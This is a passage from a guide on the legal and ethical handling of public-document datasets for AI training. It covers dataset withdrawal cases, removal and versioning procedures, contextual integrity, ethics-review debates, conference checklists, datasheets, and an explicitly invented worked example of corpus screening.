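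Stricter controls can change the legal position because, under the anonymisation draft, appropriate security can mean that only authorised users count as people who could realistically obtain the data. But the EDPB warns that access restrictions alone do not make data anonymous, so the team still has to consider what each approved user could find out.

One project can use several of these forms. A team could publish the statutes in full, give only the web addresses of company policies, and ask researchers to apply for access to the signed consultation responses.

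### What happened to datasets after their creators withdrew them

The most detailed evidence comes from *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), in which Peng, Mathur and Narayanan examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited three datasets of pictures of people, or datasets and models derived from those three. The creators of two of the three, Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M and Duke University's DukeMTMC, had withdrawn them in April 2019 after criticism of how the pictures were collected and used.

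Researchers kept using MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC after they were withdrawn. In a sample of about 20% of the citing papers, Peng and colleagues found that papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. If the sample is representative, the totals for that year are about 275 and 370. Some of these researchers may have done their experiments before the withdrawal, so not every use was necessarily a decision to ignore it. But Peng and colleagues regard their counts as lower bounds because they could not find every derivative. In an earlier post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, they counted at least 135 papers published after June 2019 that used DukeMTMC data.

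In 2020, most use was of derivatives, which the withdrawals had not removed. Peng and colleagues could no longer find the original DukeMTMC, but two derived datasets still contained its images. MS-Celeb-1M was still available from two file-sharing and archive sites. Five derived datasets contained its images, and 20 code repositories offered models trained on it.

The licences did not prevent this. The MS-Celeb-1M licence prohibited redistribution and allowed only non-commercial research, but just 3 of the 21 repositories that released trained models stated the same restriction. The licence also disappeared from official sources when Microsoft took down the website, so anyone who later found a copy of the dataset could not easily learn the terms.

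The teams that withdrew MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC did not clearly tell researchers to stop using the data, and Peng and colleagues think this may have contributed to its continued use. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". A creator of DukeMTMC apologised for breaking ethics board guidelines, but not through the dataset's official channels.

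In a more recent case, Daniel van Strien, a librarian at the AI platform Hugging Face, uploaded one million public posts from the social network Bluesky on 26 November 2024, according to Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024). The dataset showed who had written each post and when. Hundreds of people objected, and van Strien removed the dataset the day after he uploaded it, apologising for violating "principles of transparency and consent".

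The following week, 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now* found new collections of 2 million, 8 million and 298 million posts on Hugging Face, and at least six others. By 19 December, the account Aranym was offering collections of 30, 40 and 50 million. Most of these collections were much larger than the deleted file, though people often describe them as copies of it. Their makers could collect posts directly from Bluesky's public feed. At least one maker mocked the people who had complained. The publicity probably encouraged some of these collections, though others might well have appeared anyway.

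Van Strien left the dataset's page open for discussion, and users there disagreed about the removal. In *Discussion about dataset removal*, the user tobiasdrundridge supported it and disliked being "treated like a resource", but said the objection had nothing to do with legality or copyright. Another user replied that people had chosen to publish these posts and that civilisation progresses by sharing archives of published material. That argument is more convincing for government reports than for casual posts.

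Both cases concern personal data, so they are weak evidence about the harm from documents that contain none. Few people would protest if a team republished a technical standard, for example. But withdrawal failed for reasons that have little to do with personal data. Users keep copies and build new datasets from them without carrying over the licence, and anyone can collect public documents again from the source. A team that publishes company policies without permission, or standards with a dangerous misprint, should expect the same difficulty in withdrawing them. The scale may be smaller, because the image datasets were popular benchmarks and most document collections are not.

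Retracted scientific papers are a closer parallel for faulty documents. Peng and colleagues point to several studies in which other researchers kept citing papers after retraction, perhaps because many copies did not show the retraction. *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* (2025) traces such citations, both direct and indirect, of 39,449 retracted papers. It also mentions a study in which some authors resisted when told they had cited retracted work. A notice therefore needs to reach users early, before they have built much on the dataset.

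### Removing documents and numbering versions

Bluesky's developer guidelines require every service to have a way of deleting content when a user asks. Even very large datasets can offer this. 404 Media describes an earlier research collection of 235 million Bluesky posts whose creators had anonymised it and explained how people could ask to be left out. For a collection of a few thousand documents, a workable procedure has six steps:

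1. Publish a contact address that belongs to an institution, so that it still works after the student who built the dataset has left.
2. Ask for the document's web address or a quoted passage. The GDPR does not oblige a team to keep extra identifying details just to answer requests, so the person may have to say which letter is theirs.
3. Hide the document while deciding. If the GDPR applies, the team normally has a month to reply.
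4. Delete the document from every version that people can download, and from the catalogue and search index.
5. Add the document's address and checksum to a block list, so that the next collection does not restore it.
6. Release a new numbered version, record the change publicly, and notify everyone known to have a copy.

The team should require little proof when someone asks for data to be deleted. Under the scraping draft, developers should delete sensitive data if a request plausibly indicates that the data are sensitive. This standard is sensible for most requests about official documents, because losing one report out of 5,000 has very little effect on a dataset.

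A team that deletes a file from the latest version of a dataset can easily leave it available in earlier ones, because many hosting platforms keep a full history of changes. Researchers need old versions to repeat published results, so whether to delete the document from those too depends on why it has to go. If a parliament has repealed a statute, the team can leave it in the old version and mark it as out of date. If the document is a patient's letter or a copyright owner has objected, the team should delete the text everywhere and keep only a record of which versions contained it.

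Version numbers help only if people cite them. Peng and colleagues examined how 38 datasets were managed and found that none had a DOI, a permanent identifier that still works if a page moves. Only six of 60 sampled papers gave a web address or other access information for the data they used. A team can largely avoid this problem by depositing its dataset in a repository that issues a DOI and putting the exact citation, including the version number, at the top of the page.

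If the team withdraws the whole dataset, it should keep that page online and use it to give the date, the reason and the licence, and to state whether people should stop using their copies and anything they have made from them. Peng and colleagues also want creators to make the withdrawal visible wherever derivatives remain available, and conferences to require authors to check whether a dataset has been withdrawn. Withdrawal can also hinder research, because researchers may need a dataset to study the systems built on it. The team could keep a restricted copy for this purpose, provided it has a lawful reason to hold the data.

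Dataset creators told Peng and colleagues that their work is already undervalued and that a duty of long-term care could make it even less attractive. This is a fair objection to elaborate procedures, but a small collection of official documents may attract only a few removal requests a year. A team that answers such a request should promise to remove the document only from its dataset, because deleting data from models already trained on it is much harder.

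## Whether review is worthwhile when no rule requires it

Withdrawing a dataset after release rarely works, so a team has to find any serious problem before it publishes. An ethics board may not help, because it will usually conclude that there is nothing to review in public documents that contain no information about people. Some critics think research ethics rules therefore leave real harms unexamined. Their opponents think boards already review too much and would do little good by reviewing more.

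The critics' best evidence comes from data about people, and most of it doesn't apply to statutes or technical standards. Their concerns about harm to groups and about later uses of data do apply to documents that name nobody, but an ethics board is seldom the right body to address them. A team loses little by skipping review for most collections of institutional documents, though for a few it should ask someone who knows the subject to read the documents before release.

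### Contextual integrity

People who reject the "already public" argument often rely on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy from *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). Nissenbaum argued that gathering or sharing information is fair only when done in ways that suit the setting it came from. A patient expects a doctor to discuss an illness with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer. People in public places also have expectations about who will record them and why.

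Nissenbaum's later paper, *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each movement of information by five features. One is the transmission principle, the condition under which information passes from one party to another. The table applies all five to the signed consultation response in which a woman describes her illness.

| Feature | The ministry publishes the response | A team adds it to a training set |
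|---|---|---|
| Sender | The ministry | The dataset team |
| Recipient | People who follow the policy | Model developers anywhere |
| Subject | The woman | The woman |
| Type of information | Her illness and her views on benefits | The same |
| Transmission principle | She accepted publication in order to influence the policy | Nobody asked her |

In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis explains the analysis in two steps. First, a new use is suspect if it departs from the norms of the original setting. Second, a suspect use may still be acceptable if it serves the purposes of that setting or broader moral and political values. A model that helps officials summarise consultation responses arguably serves the purpose for which the woman wrote, while one that writes advertisements for medicines does not. The fact that her response is public is relevant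 but doesn't settle whether a use is acceptable.

Other critics whom Diamantis cites object that the theory is too vague, because two conscientious people can apply it to the same facts and disagree. Diamantis adds that if courts adopted it, well-funded companies would usually win the argument about what the norms are. That worry matters less when a team decides for itself, but a team that wants to publish also has an interest in finding that the norms allow it.

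A standard for steel bolts has no subject, so there is no one whose expectations its reuse could violate.

### The Facebook, OkCupid and Banksy cases

In September 2008, researchers from Harvard and the University of California, Los Angeles released data from the Facebook profiles of about 1,700 students, almost a whole year group at an unnamed American college, as part of a project called "Tastes, Ties, and Time". Michael Zimmer recounts in *But the data is already public* (2010) that the researchers had permission from Facebook and the college, and that Harvard's ethics board had approved the release. They removed names and identification numbers, held back details of the students' cultural tastes, and made users of the data agree not to re-identify anyone.

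Within days, Zimmer worked out that the college was Harvard without opening the dataset. The public codebook gave the size of the class and listed unusual degree subjects, and the lead researcher had described Harvard's housing system in a recorded talk. Zimmer did not try to identify any students, but the codebook showed that only one student identified as Albanian, so a classmate could probably have found that student's record. The researchers stopped approving access requests in early October, and the data were still offline a year later.

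Some of the profiles may not have been public. The assistants who downloaded them belonged to Harvard's Facebook network, so they could see pages that students had shared only with others at Harvard.

The lead researcher, Jason Kaufman, compared the project to sitting in a public square and taking notes on the people there. Zimmer gave the good reply that an observer in a square sees only whoever happens to pass, and learns little about them. The Facebook team had collected the politics, sexual interests and friendships of a whole class, and planned to do so every year for four years. Zimmer also argued that taking information out of its intended setting and collecting it in a database offends people's dignity even if it causes no tangible harm. That argument is harder to apply to official documents, since few engineers would feel insulted by a dataset that includes their published reports.

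The same defence reappeared in May 2016, when Danish researchers published data from nearly 70,000 profiles on the dating site OkCupid. Hackett (2016) reported in *Researchers Caused an Uproar By Publishing Data From 70,000 OkCupid Users* that the data included usernames, drug use and intimate sexual details. According to PRIM&R's *OkCupid and the Ethics of Big Data Research*, when the lead researcher, Emil Kirkegaard, was asked whether the team had tried to anonymise the data, he answered, "No. Data is already public."

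The draft paper argued that releasing the data "merely presents it in a more useful form", which Zimmer quotes in *Wired Editorial* (2016) as an all-too-familiar excuse. The more useful form is the problem, because it let anyone search a single file for a colleague's username. Kirkegaard told Retraction Watch that the hosting site eventually removed the data because OkCupid had filed a copyright claim (*Publicly available data on thousands of OkCupid users pulled over copyright claim*, 2016), so nobody had to rule on the ethics of the release.

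A third case is closer to a collection of documents, because the researchers used public records and publications. In *Where are human subjects in Big Data research?*, Metcalf and Crawford (2016) describe an attempt to confirm the identity of the anonymous artist Banksy. A newspaper had already named a man. The researchers looked up his and his wife's former addresses in electoral rolls, and compared these and other places in his life with the locations of Banksy's works. They tested no other candidates. In their ethical note, they said they respected the man's privacy and had "thus only used data in the public domain". They also said an independent ethics board had reviewed the study.

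All three cases involve living people whom someone could single out, so they don't justify reviewing a collection of statutes. They are relevant to a team that thinks its documents name nobody but hasn't checked what a reader could learn by combining them.

### Harm to groups

Metcalf and Crawford argue that US rules wrongly treat the risk of research as depending on what the data are and how researchers obtain them, when much of it depends on what researchers do with the data afterwards. In one of their examples, New York City released records of 173 million taxi rides in 2013. The city had disguised the drivers' licence numbers, but others quickly reversed this and could work out individual drivers' incomes. Another researcher showed how to guess which drivers were devout Muslims by checking who stopped at prayer times.

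That guess could harm Muslim drivers as a group, including those it was wrong about. Metcalf and Crawford object that the rules require researchers to track only harm to individuals. They also warn against assuming the worst, because research that could help lenders discriminate could also help expose discrimination.

Critics particularly blame one sentence of the Common Rule, in 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2). Under it, a board should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, among the risks (HHS, *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018).

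How much the sentence excludes is debatable. In *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (March 2022), the federal advisory committee SACHRP reads it as excluding only remote and speculative effects. In a study of aggression in the younger brothers of teenagers with criminal records, for example, the committee thinks a board should consider whether publishing the results would stigmatise these families, because that harm would follow directly from the study. It thinks the board should ignore the possibility that politicians will use the results to justify surveillance of such families.

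This is a recommendation about what boards should do, so it is compatible with SACHRP's later prediction that most boards would not consider harm to groups. Resnik, Hosseini and Cobb report in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Clinical Research* that some researchers and bioethicists now think the sentence restricts boards unnecessarily.

However, repealing it would make almost no difference to collections of public documents, because Section 46.111 sets the conditions for approving research that the Common Rule covers. A board never applies those conditions to a project that has no human subjects or is exempt.

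SACHRP warned that much AI research complies with the rules without protecting people adequately, partly because it doubted that the line between private and public information is still ethically meaningful. The committee also thought that researchers could infer so much from combined datasets that they might in effect study "virtual subjects" without following the rules for real ones. It asked HHS to consider harm to groups when deciding which AI projects to fund, and to create forums where affected groups could be heard.

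The committee's example of group harm is research at Arizona State University on blood samples from members of the Havasupai Tribe. The members had given the samples for a study of diabetes, but researchers later used them to investigate schizophrenia and the tribe's origins. The research on origins conflicted with the tribe's own account of its history. The samples came from individuals, but a published report on a people's origins could cause similar offence without naming anyone.

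Text can also harm a group in less obvious ways. Suppose a town publishes ten years of police summaries with no names or addresses, and most of the thefts in them happened on one housing estate. A model trained on the summaries may associate the estate with crime, and an insurer that uses the model may charge everyone there more. SACHRP also points out that the people who assemble a dataset are often not the people who use it, so users may not know its limits. For example, if a team collects privacy policies only from large companies, a compliance tool trained on them may wrongly flag a small shop's lawful policy.

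The main criticisms differ in whether they depend on there being a person in the data:

| Criticism | Does it need a person in the data? | What a team with documents that name nobody can do |
|---|---|---|
| Publication does not make every later use fair | Yes | Nothing |
| Combining sources can expose someone | Yes, though the person may be identifiable only after the combination | Look for pairs such as the accident report and the plant's annual reports |
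| Research can harm a group | No | Look for texts about a small or disadvantaged group |
| Boards must ignore long-range effects | No, but the provision applies only to research that a board reviews | Consider those effects itself |
| Unrepresentative data lead to unfair tools | No | State which institutions, places and years are missing |

### The case against wider review

The historian Zachary Schrag is probably the best-known opponent of ethics review outside medicine. In *The Case Against Ethics Review in the Social Sciences* (2011), he organised decades of complaints into a general argument that boards impose silly restrictions, lack expertise in the research they judge, and apply medical principles that do not fit other fields. He also called review a solution in search of a problem, because its supporters had not shown that social scientists were doing much harm without it.

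The 2014 National Academies report summarises two 2011 reviews of earlier studies. Silberman and Kahn found 52 studies that had measured the time or money spent on board review of health research. Waiting times were long and varied a good deal, often between institutions reviewing the same research plan. Abbott and Grady looked for studies of whether boards protect research participants and found none.

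The second finding does not show that boards fail to protect anyone, because nobody had measured whether they do. The figures on delay are also a poor guide for dataset teams, since a board can decide that it has nothing to review much faster than it can assess a clinical trial at ten hospitals. But the burden of proof should fall on those who want more review, and they have little evidence beyond individual cases.

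Two of those cases also support the other side, because lack of review was not the problem in either. Boards approved the Facebook release and reviewed the Banksy study. Zimmer concluded that boards need better training and that researchers should bring in people with other expertise. Schrag's supporters could reply that a board that doesn't understand the data gives researchers false reassurance. But Kaufman said the board had "helped quite a bit", and admitted that his team had not consulted privacy experts.

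Review can also obstruct valuable work. Metcalf and Crawford, who want more oversight of data science, describe a study in intensive care units that required doctors to follow a simple checklist when inserting catheters. The study saved 1,500 lives and $200 million in 18 months, but the researchers faced penalties because they had not obtained consent from every patient and practitioner.

An older objection to review concerns free inquiry. In 1979 Duster and colleagues discussed a field study of racial discrimination in housing that relied on interviews with landlords. If the researchers had needed every landlord's consent, as the medical model requires, the landlords who discriminated could have kept themselves out of the study. Similarly, someone who collects company policies or government reports may want to show that the institutions behind them behave badly. A board that worried about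 harm to those institutions could protect them from criticism. The sentence on long-range effects has some merit because it stops a board from blocking research whose results might embarrass a government.

The strongest objection to reviewing institutional documents is that they have no participant to protect. Metcalf and Crawford cite a 2002 paper in which Bassett and O'Riordan argued that internet research studies cultural texts and so belongs with history and biography. Their argument is doubtful for a support forum, where people talk to one another about their lives, but it is clearly right for a technical standard.

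SACHRP said that complaints about ethics boards' "mission creep" do not justify ignoring risks to people outside a study, but it wanted boards to consider those risks only when they are direct and greater than minimal. It did not propose board review for research on data that identify nobody. It acknowledged that publishing the findings could harm a group, but gave responsibility for preventing this to researchers, their institutions, sponsors and journal editors. SACHRP is the critics' most official source, and its position does not support sending a collection of statutes to an ethics board.

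Voluntary review can also become compulsory in practice. When HHS introduced broad exemptions in 1981, it expected them to reduce review boards' workload significantly. According to the National Academies, most institutions then asked their boards to decide what was exempt, so the boards still had to look at nearly everything. A university that encourages teams to submit harmless datasets for advice could easily end up with the same result.

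### Review by funders and conferences

Researchers who apply to one of Stanford University's main AI funding programmes must complete a review before they receive the money, whether or not their project has human subjects. They write a short statement about the harm the project could do to society and how they would reduce it. A panel from several disciplines reads the statement and can ask for changes. *Ethics and Society Review* (2021), by Bernstein and colleagues, describes the scheme, and SACHRP included the paper in its reading list on AI ethics.

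In its first year the panel considered 41 proposals. The problems it raised most often were harm to minority groups, failure to involve the people affected, possible misuse, and unrepresentative data. Each of these can arise even when the documents name nobody. In surveys and interviews, 58% of the researchers said the process had influenced their project's design, and all of them were willing to go through it again.

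These results are encouraging, but they are researchers' opinions and do not measure how much harm the panel prevented. There was no comparison group of similar projects without review. Researchers whose grants depend on a panel may also hesitate to criticise it. The scheme's best feature is its timing, because a team that has not yet collected any data can still change its plans easily.

Conference review comes much later. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, introduced ethics review in 2020, when it received more than 9,000 papers. Technical reviewers flagged concerns, and ethics specialists assessed 13 papers. The organisers rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven on condition that the researchers made changes, such as removing a problematic dataset. The conference has since added a checklist for all submissions.

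Such a system adds almost no work for harmless projects, because specialists read only the few papers that somebody flags. But technical reviewers may miss a problem outside their field, such as a report that reveals too much about a laboratory procedure. The dataset may also have been online for months by the time they read the paper, and rejecting the paper does not take the dataset down.

The National Academies supported a lighter system for low-risk studies that use private information. Researchers would have registered each study with a board and written a plan for protecting the data, and the board would have audited a small sample instead of reviewing every study. The 2017 revision of the Common Rule did not adopt this system, but a university could use something similar for datasets. If it checked one in twenty of the projects whose researchers said their data contained nothing about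 people, it would learn how often they were wrong without adding much work for the rest.

### When a team should ask for review anyway

A team compiling a dataset of 5,000 statutes can reasonably skip review. Outside advice is worth seeking if the documents could cause serious harm that the team is not qualified to recognise.

Dangerous technical content is the clearest example. Old government reports may explain how to grow a pathogen, make an explosive or disable a control system. Each report may already be online, but a cleaned-up collection can save someone with bad intentions a lot of work. A typical ethics board is no better than the team at judging which details are dangerous. SACHRP notes that boards rely on separate committees for biological and radiation safety. A dataset team could ask a member of such a committee, or another specialist, to read the relevant reports before release.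 This is worth a day's work because nobody can recall the dataset afterwards.

Specialists may recommend removing anything that sounds alarming, including safety information that engineers need. The team should therefore ask how much easier the dataset would make a harmful act for someone who can already search the web, and remove material only if it would make the act more than slightly easier.

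**Texts about a small community** are the other main example. Removing names does little to protect the residents of a village of 200 people if a report describes the village's problems with alcohol. The most useful reviewer is someone from the community, and Indigenous peoples may have a representative body to approach. A health researcher or local historian who has worked there can also help, though outsiders may not know what residents consider sensitive.

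Whether review is worthwhile can depend more on the intended use than on the documents. Housing regulations are harmless as training data for a search tool, but a model that uses them to decide who gets a flat could treat some applicants unfairly. A team building such a model should have people who understand housing decisions review the design. A team that only publishes the regulations cannot review every possible use, so the best it can do is describe what the collection leaves out.

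A useful review of this kind can be small. The team writes two pages on the sources, the intended users and the worst plausible misuse, attaches the twenty documents that worry it most, and sends them to one or two people with no stake in publication. The team should agree on a deadline and decide beforehand who has the final say. If the reviewers find a problem in three of 5,000 documents, the team can leave those out and publish the rest on schedule.

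## Recording the decision: a worked example

Someone may ask about a dataset years after its release, when the people who decided it needed no review have moved to other jobs. A written record lets their successors answer and check whether the reasons still hold. Controllers also need a record as evidence. In its draft on anonymisation, the EDPB expects them to document how they made data anonymous and how they tested the result, and to keep those documents.

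### What to write down

A useful record has five entries for each type of document. For a group of statutes, they might read as follows:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Facts checked | Two people opened 40 statutes from each source. The only living people they found were the ministers who had signed. |
| Rule applied | Common Rule: a signature on a public law is not private information. GDPR: the signature is personal data, but the provisions are not. |
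| Who decided | The university's ethics office for the Common Rule, the institute's director for the GDPR |
| Date | 14 and 21 September 2026 |
| What would reopen the question | Adding acts about named individuals |

Teams most often leave out the facts behind the decision. A later reader who sees only "no personal data" can't tell whether somebody searched the documents or assumed the answer.

They also tend to forget the last entry. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) gives a good model for it in its list of pre-cleared datasets. Researchers must go back to the board if they merge datasets in a way that may identify people, add identifiable data, or combine a listed dataset with private information or contact with people.

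A supplier's contract can also require review that the regulations don't. The NBER gives the example of coded data from the US National Institutes of Health. Federal regulators have advised that using these data is not human subjects research, but the access agreement often requires a review board's approval anyway, and the NBER's researchers must comply. A team that gets reports from an archive should check the archive's access terms for a similar clause.

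A security incident can reopen the data-protection question too, for example if someone leaks the key to coded names.

### What NeurIPS and the ACL conferences ask

In Question 15 of the NeurIPS checklist, authors report whether they described the risks to participants and obtained an ethics board's approval for research with human subjects. They can answer "N/A" if the paper involves neither crowdsourcing nor human subjects.

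The code of ethics in NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026) requires authors to follow their institution's review process if the researchers, or a technical system, interact directly with people. If the institution has no such process, colleagues can review the work informally. This requirement is narrower than the Common Rule, which can apply without any contact.

The code's rules on data are broader and also apply to public datasets. Authors should minimise the exposure of personally identifiable information unless the people concerned have given informed consent. Anyone who creates a dataset with "real data of real people" should ask for explicit consent or explain why they couldn't. A team that keeps engineers' names in a set of reports without asking for their consent should therefore explain why to NeurIPS, even if an ethics board has nothing to review.

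The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing research, has its own checklist. In question B4, ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to those conferences, asks how authors checked whether their data names or uniquely identifies anyone, and suggests that they describe the method, such as a script or a manual sample. B4 has no exception for public text, so it is closer to the GDPR's test than to the Common Rule's. Under question B2, authors who use data without consent should justify their legal basis.

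Questions D3 (consent) and D4 (ethics review) come under a heading about human annotators and research with human participants. A team that only collected documents can answer "no" to the heading and skip both. However, D3 covers people whose data the authors are "using/curating", which would include the engineers. D4 mentions only approval and exemption, so a team with a finding of "not human subjects research" has to explain that in its own words.

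A properly justified "no" is not a reason to reject a paper, but an incorrect or misleading checklist can be. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), ACL conferences publish the completed checklists with accepted papers, starting with EMNLP 2025, so readers can check the answers themselves.

### How papers answer

Ethics review used to be very rare in language processing. Santy, Rani and Choudhury (2021), in *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature*, searched papers for phrases such as "review board" and "consent form". Researchers had sought approval for fewer than 0.8% of the papers published since 2006 and fewer than 1.3% of those published since 2016. Santy, Rani and Choudhury then read 58 of the papers for which approval was sought. Most involved approval for collecting data from people, annotation or user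 studies. Seven involved approval for scraping and one for reusing existing data.

These figures are counts of approvals, and nobody knows how many of the other papers needed one. A study of grammar in old newspapers, for example, does not. University papers mentioned approval more often (0.67%) than industry papers (0.12%). This surprised Santy and colleagues, who expected companies to face more regulation. The difference may be partly because the Common Rule seldom binds companies that fund their own research.

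Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, used a language model to extract the answers from 3,214 published EMNLP 2025 checklists. They checked 2,911 of the extracted items by hand and found three errors. In the main track, about 45% of the justifications for a "no" were empty or had ten words or fewer. About 15.5% of the checklists had contradictory answers, usually a "no" to a heading and a "yes" to a question under it.

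Word counts are a crude measure of quality, as Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge. "These are statutes, and we removed the signatures" is a decent answer in only eight words. Their finding on B4 matters more here. It had the fewest "yes" answers of the questions about datasets and other research materials and, they report, the highest rate of "N/A". They suggest that most authors either had data that needed no anonymising or never checked, and the checklist doesn't show which.

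Two papers justify answering "N/A" in the NeurIPS checklist without mentioning whether their data contain identifiable private information. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) says that the study analyses public data "with no human participants". *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) adds that using two publicly released datasets brings no additional risk to the people who contributed to them. "N/A" may well be correct in both cases.

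### Justifications in published datasheets

*AGB-DE* (2024), a corpus of clauses from German consumer contracts, includes a good justification and a bad one in its datasheet. Asked whether people knew about the data collection, its creators answered that there is "no information about individuals in the data". If they checked this, it settles most of the other questions too. Asked about the GDPR, they answered that the dataset complies "since only publicly available information was collected". That reason fails because the GDPR also covers public information about people, and they could have repeated their first answer instead.

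*A Fine-grained Chinese Software Privacy Policy Dataset for Sequence Labeling* (2022) states that public privacy policies were gathered "without posing any ethical problems". It gives sensible reasons for calling the policies public, such as app stores' requirement that developers provide them. It also states that no private information was collected, but that statement describes no search for names or contact details.

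*LegalBench* (2023), a set of legal reasoning tasks for language models, has a more candid datasheet. Its creators accepted that the data relate to people "insofar as it draws text from documents which relate to people", or that people created, which is the broad reading Gebru and colleagues recommend. On consent, the creators noted only that the documents are generally public and already widely accessible. That may explain why they asked nobody, but a clear answer would have first stated that they did not ask.

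The best of these datasheets is for *The Cambridge Law Corpus* (2023), which contains personal data. The corpus holds more than 250,000 British court judgments, all already public, but its creators still obtained two ethics reviews. A University of Cambridge committee approved the project on 4 April 2022, and the Swedish Ethical Review Authority approved it in May 2022. The datasheet includes the reference number for the Swedish approval. The creators acknowledged that the judgments contain names and sensitive details, said they had not notified anyone, and identified the legal exemption they relied on. They also limited access to researchers with ethical clearance and promised to remove information on request.

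Even in this datasheet, two answers are unclear. The answer on consent is "Not relevant", but "No" with the legal basis would have been clearer. The answer on impact assessment refers to the ethics approval and the safeguards without making clear whether anyone carried out a formal DPIA. The GDPR would probably require one for this many judgments, some of which are about crimes and children.

The fact that text is public is enough to answer at least one question in the datasheet template, which is whether the data might be confidential. The Cambridge corpus datasheet states that the courts and others had already published the judgments.

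### An invented corpus of 6,000 documents

The corpus, team and figures in this example are invented. A private research institute in the Netherlands and an American university with a federal grant want to publish 6,000 English-language documents for training models to summarise official and technical text. They choose the purpose and the collection criteria together, so they are jointly responsible under the GDPR. Because of the federal grant, the Common Rule applies if the work involves human subjects.

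Before downloading the collection, they open a few examples from each source and note who appears in them. Their criteria already exclude acts about named individuals and policies of businesses run by one person.

| Documents | Living people in them | US ethics outcome | GDPR outcome | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 statutes | Ministers who signed | Not human subjects research | Non-personal once the signatures are gone | Redact |
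| 1,800 company policies | Data protection officers | Not human subjects research | Non-personal once names and individual email addresses are gone | Redact |
| 900 technical reports | Authors, and people they thank or cite | Not human subjects research | Low-risk personal data, even after redaction | Redact and separate |
| 400 consultation responses from organisations | Signatories, perhaps clients | Not human subjects research, if no client is identifiable | Non-personal once both are gone | Redact and read in full |
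| 200 consultation responses from individuals | Respondents and their relatives | Not human subjects research, or exempt | Personal data, some about health | Drop |
| 300 court judgments | Parties, witnesses, lawyers, judges | Not human subjects research, or exempt | Personal data, some about health and convictions | Move to a separate project |

Under US rules, the team could keep the individuals' responses. The respondents knew that the government would publish their words, and exemption 4 would cover what they wrote about a relative's illness. The team still drops the responses because they would do little to teach a model to summarise, and for every relative the institute would need an exception to the GDPR's ban on processing health data.

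The university sends its ethics office a two-page description of the remaining 5,500 documents, with the most awkward examples attached. On 14 September 2026 the office determines in writing that the project involves no human subjects.

The team checks copyright separately. The statutes and reports have open licences, and the terms of the consultation allow reuse. A trade association supplies the company policies with its members' permission to publish them.

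### Scoring the DPIA criteria

The institute first checks the Dutch regulator's list of processing that requires a DPIA and finds no entry that matches its plan. It then scores the plan against the nine criteria, once for all 6,000 documents and once for the 5,500.

| Criterion | 6,000 documents | 5,500 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive or highly personal data | Met, because of illnesses and convictions | Not met |
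| Vulnerable people | Met, because of patients and children | Not met |
| Innovative technology | Treated as met | Treated as met |
| Evaluating or scoring people | Not met | Not met |
| Automated decisions with serious effects | Not met | Not met |
| Systematic monitoring | Not met | Not met |
| Large scale | Not met | Not met |
| Combining datasets unexpectedly | Not met | Not met |
| Preventing people from using a right, service or contract | Not met | Not met |
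| **Total** | **3** | **1** |

The judgments alone would raise the score to three, so the institute would have to complete a DPIA before collecting anything. Moving them to a separate project lets the institute publish the rest sooner and gives it time to complete the DPIA for the judgments and set up access controls like those of the Cambridge corpus.

A score of one doesn't prove that the risk is low, so the director also writes down a reason for judging it low: the remaining information about people concerns their published professional work. The director signs the screening on 21 September, after consulting the institute's data protection officer.

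### Redacting, searching and sampling

Collection starts the next day. The statutes arrive with signatures, so the GDPR applies to them until the team removes the signatures. The EDPB points out that anonymising data is itself processing and needs a legal basis. The institute relies on legitimate interest. Redacting quickly and deleting the original files strengthen its case because both limit the effect on the people concerned. The institute keeps each document's web address and checksum.

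The team runs pattern filters and a name detector over all 5,500 documents, checks what they flag, and replaces names and contact details with placeholders. Someone then reads a random 300 of the 4,200 statutes and policies in full, comparing each redacted text with its original, and finds no names.

By the rule of three, up to about 1% of these 4,200 documents, or about 42, could still contain a name. A random sample would include about 171 statutes and 129 policies, so the limit for the policies alone is higher, at about 2.3%. That is also about 42 documents, so all the missed names could be in the policies.

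The team therefore records that names are rare in the statutes and policies, and avoids the word "anonymous". Any names that remain probably belong to ministers or data protection officers. The institute's legitimate-interest assessment also covers these names, and its public notice tells people how to have a name removed.

**The technical reports** need more work. The team deletes bylines, contact details, acknowledgements and reference lists. It keeps the engineers' recommendations, because a summary of a bridge inspection is useless without them. As with the bridge report, the recommendations may be personal data even without names, so the institute treats all 900 reports as personal data and stores them in a separate folder.

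About 700 reports include an author's email address. Before deleting the addresses, the institute writes to these authors to explain the project and their right to object. The message contains no questions, so sending it doesn't make the authors human subjects. Three authors object, and the team removes their reports.

The search also finds four accident reports about injured workers whom readers could identify from their employers' annual reports. The ethics office had based its determination on documents without such private information, so the university tells the office about the four reports. The team deletes them, and on 20 October the office confirms its determination for the remaining documents.

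Two people read all 400 responses from organisations. Eleven, mostly from charities, contain case studies of clients, and the team drops them because changing the clients' names would not hide who they are. An outside safety engineer reads the 20 technical reports that worry the team most and asks for no changes.

On 1 December 2026 the team releases 5,482 documents as plain text, without file properties or an author column in the catalogue: 2,400 statutes, 1,800 policies, 893 reports and 389 responses. The record lists what would reopen the decisions:

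- adding a new type of document or linking the corpus to another dataset
- interviewing anyone who appears in the documents
- using the corpus to assess people or companies
- a report from a user that a statute or policy contains a name
- a change to the Common Rule or to the GDPR's definition of personal data

If none of these happens, the team will review the record on 1 December 2027 anyway.

### The completed answers

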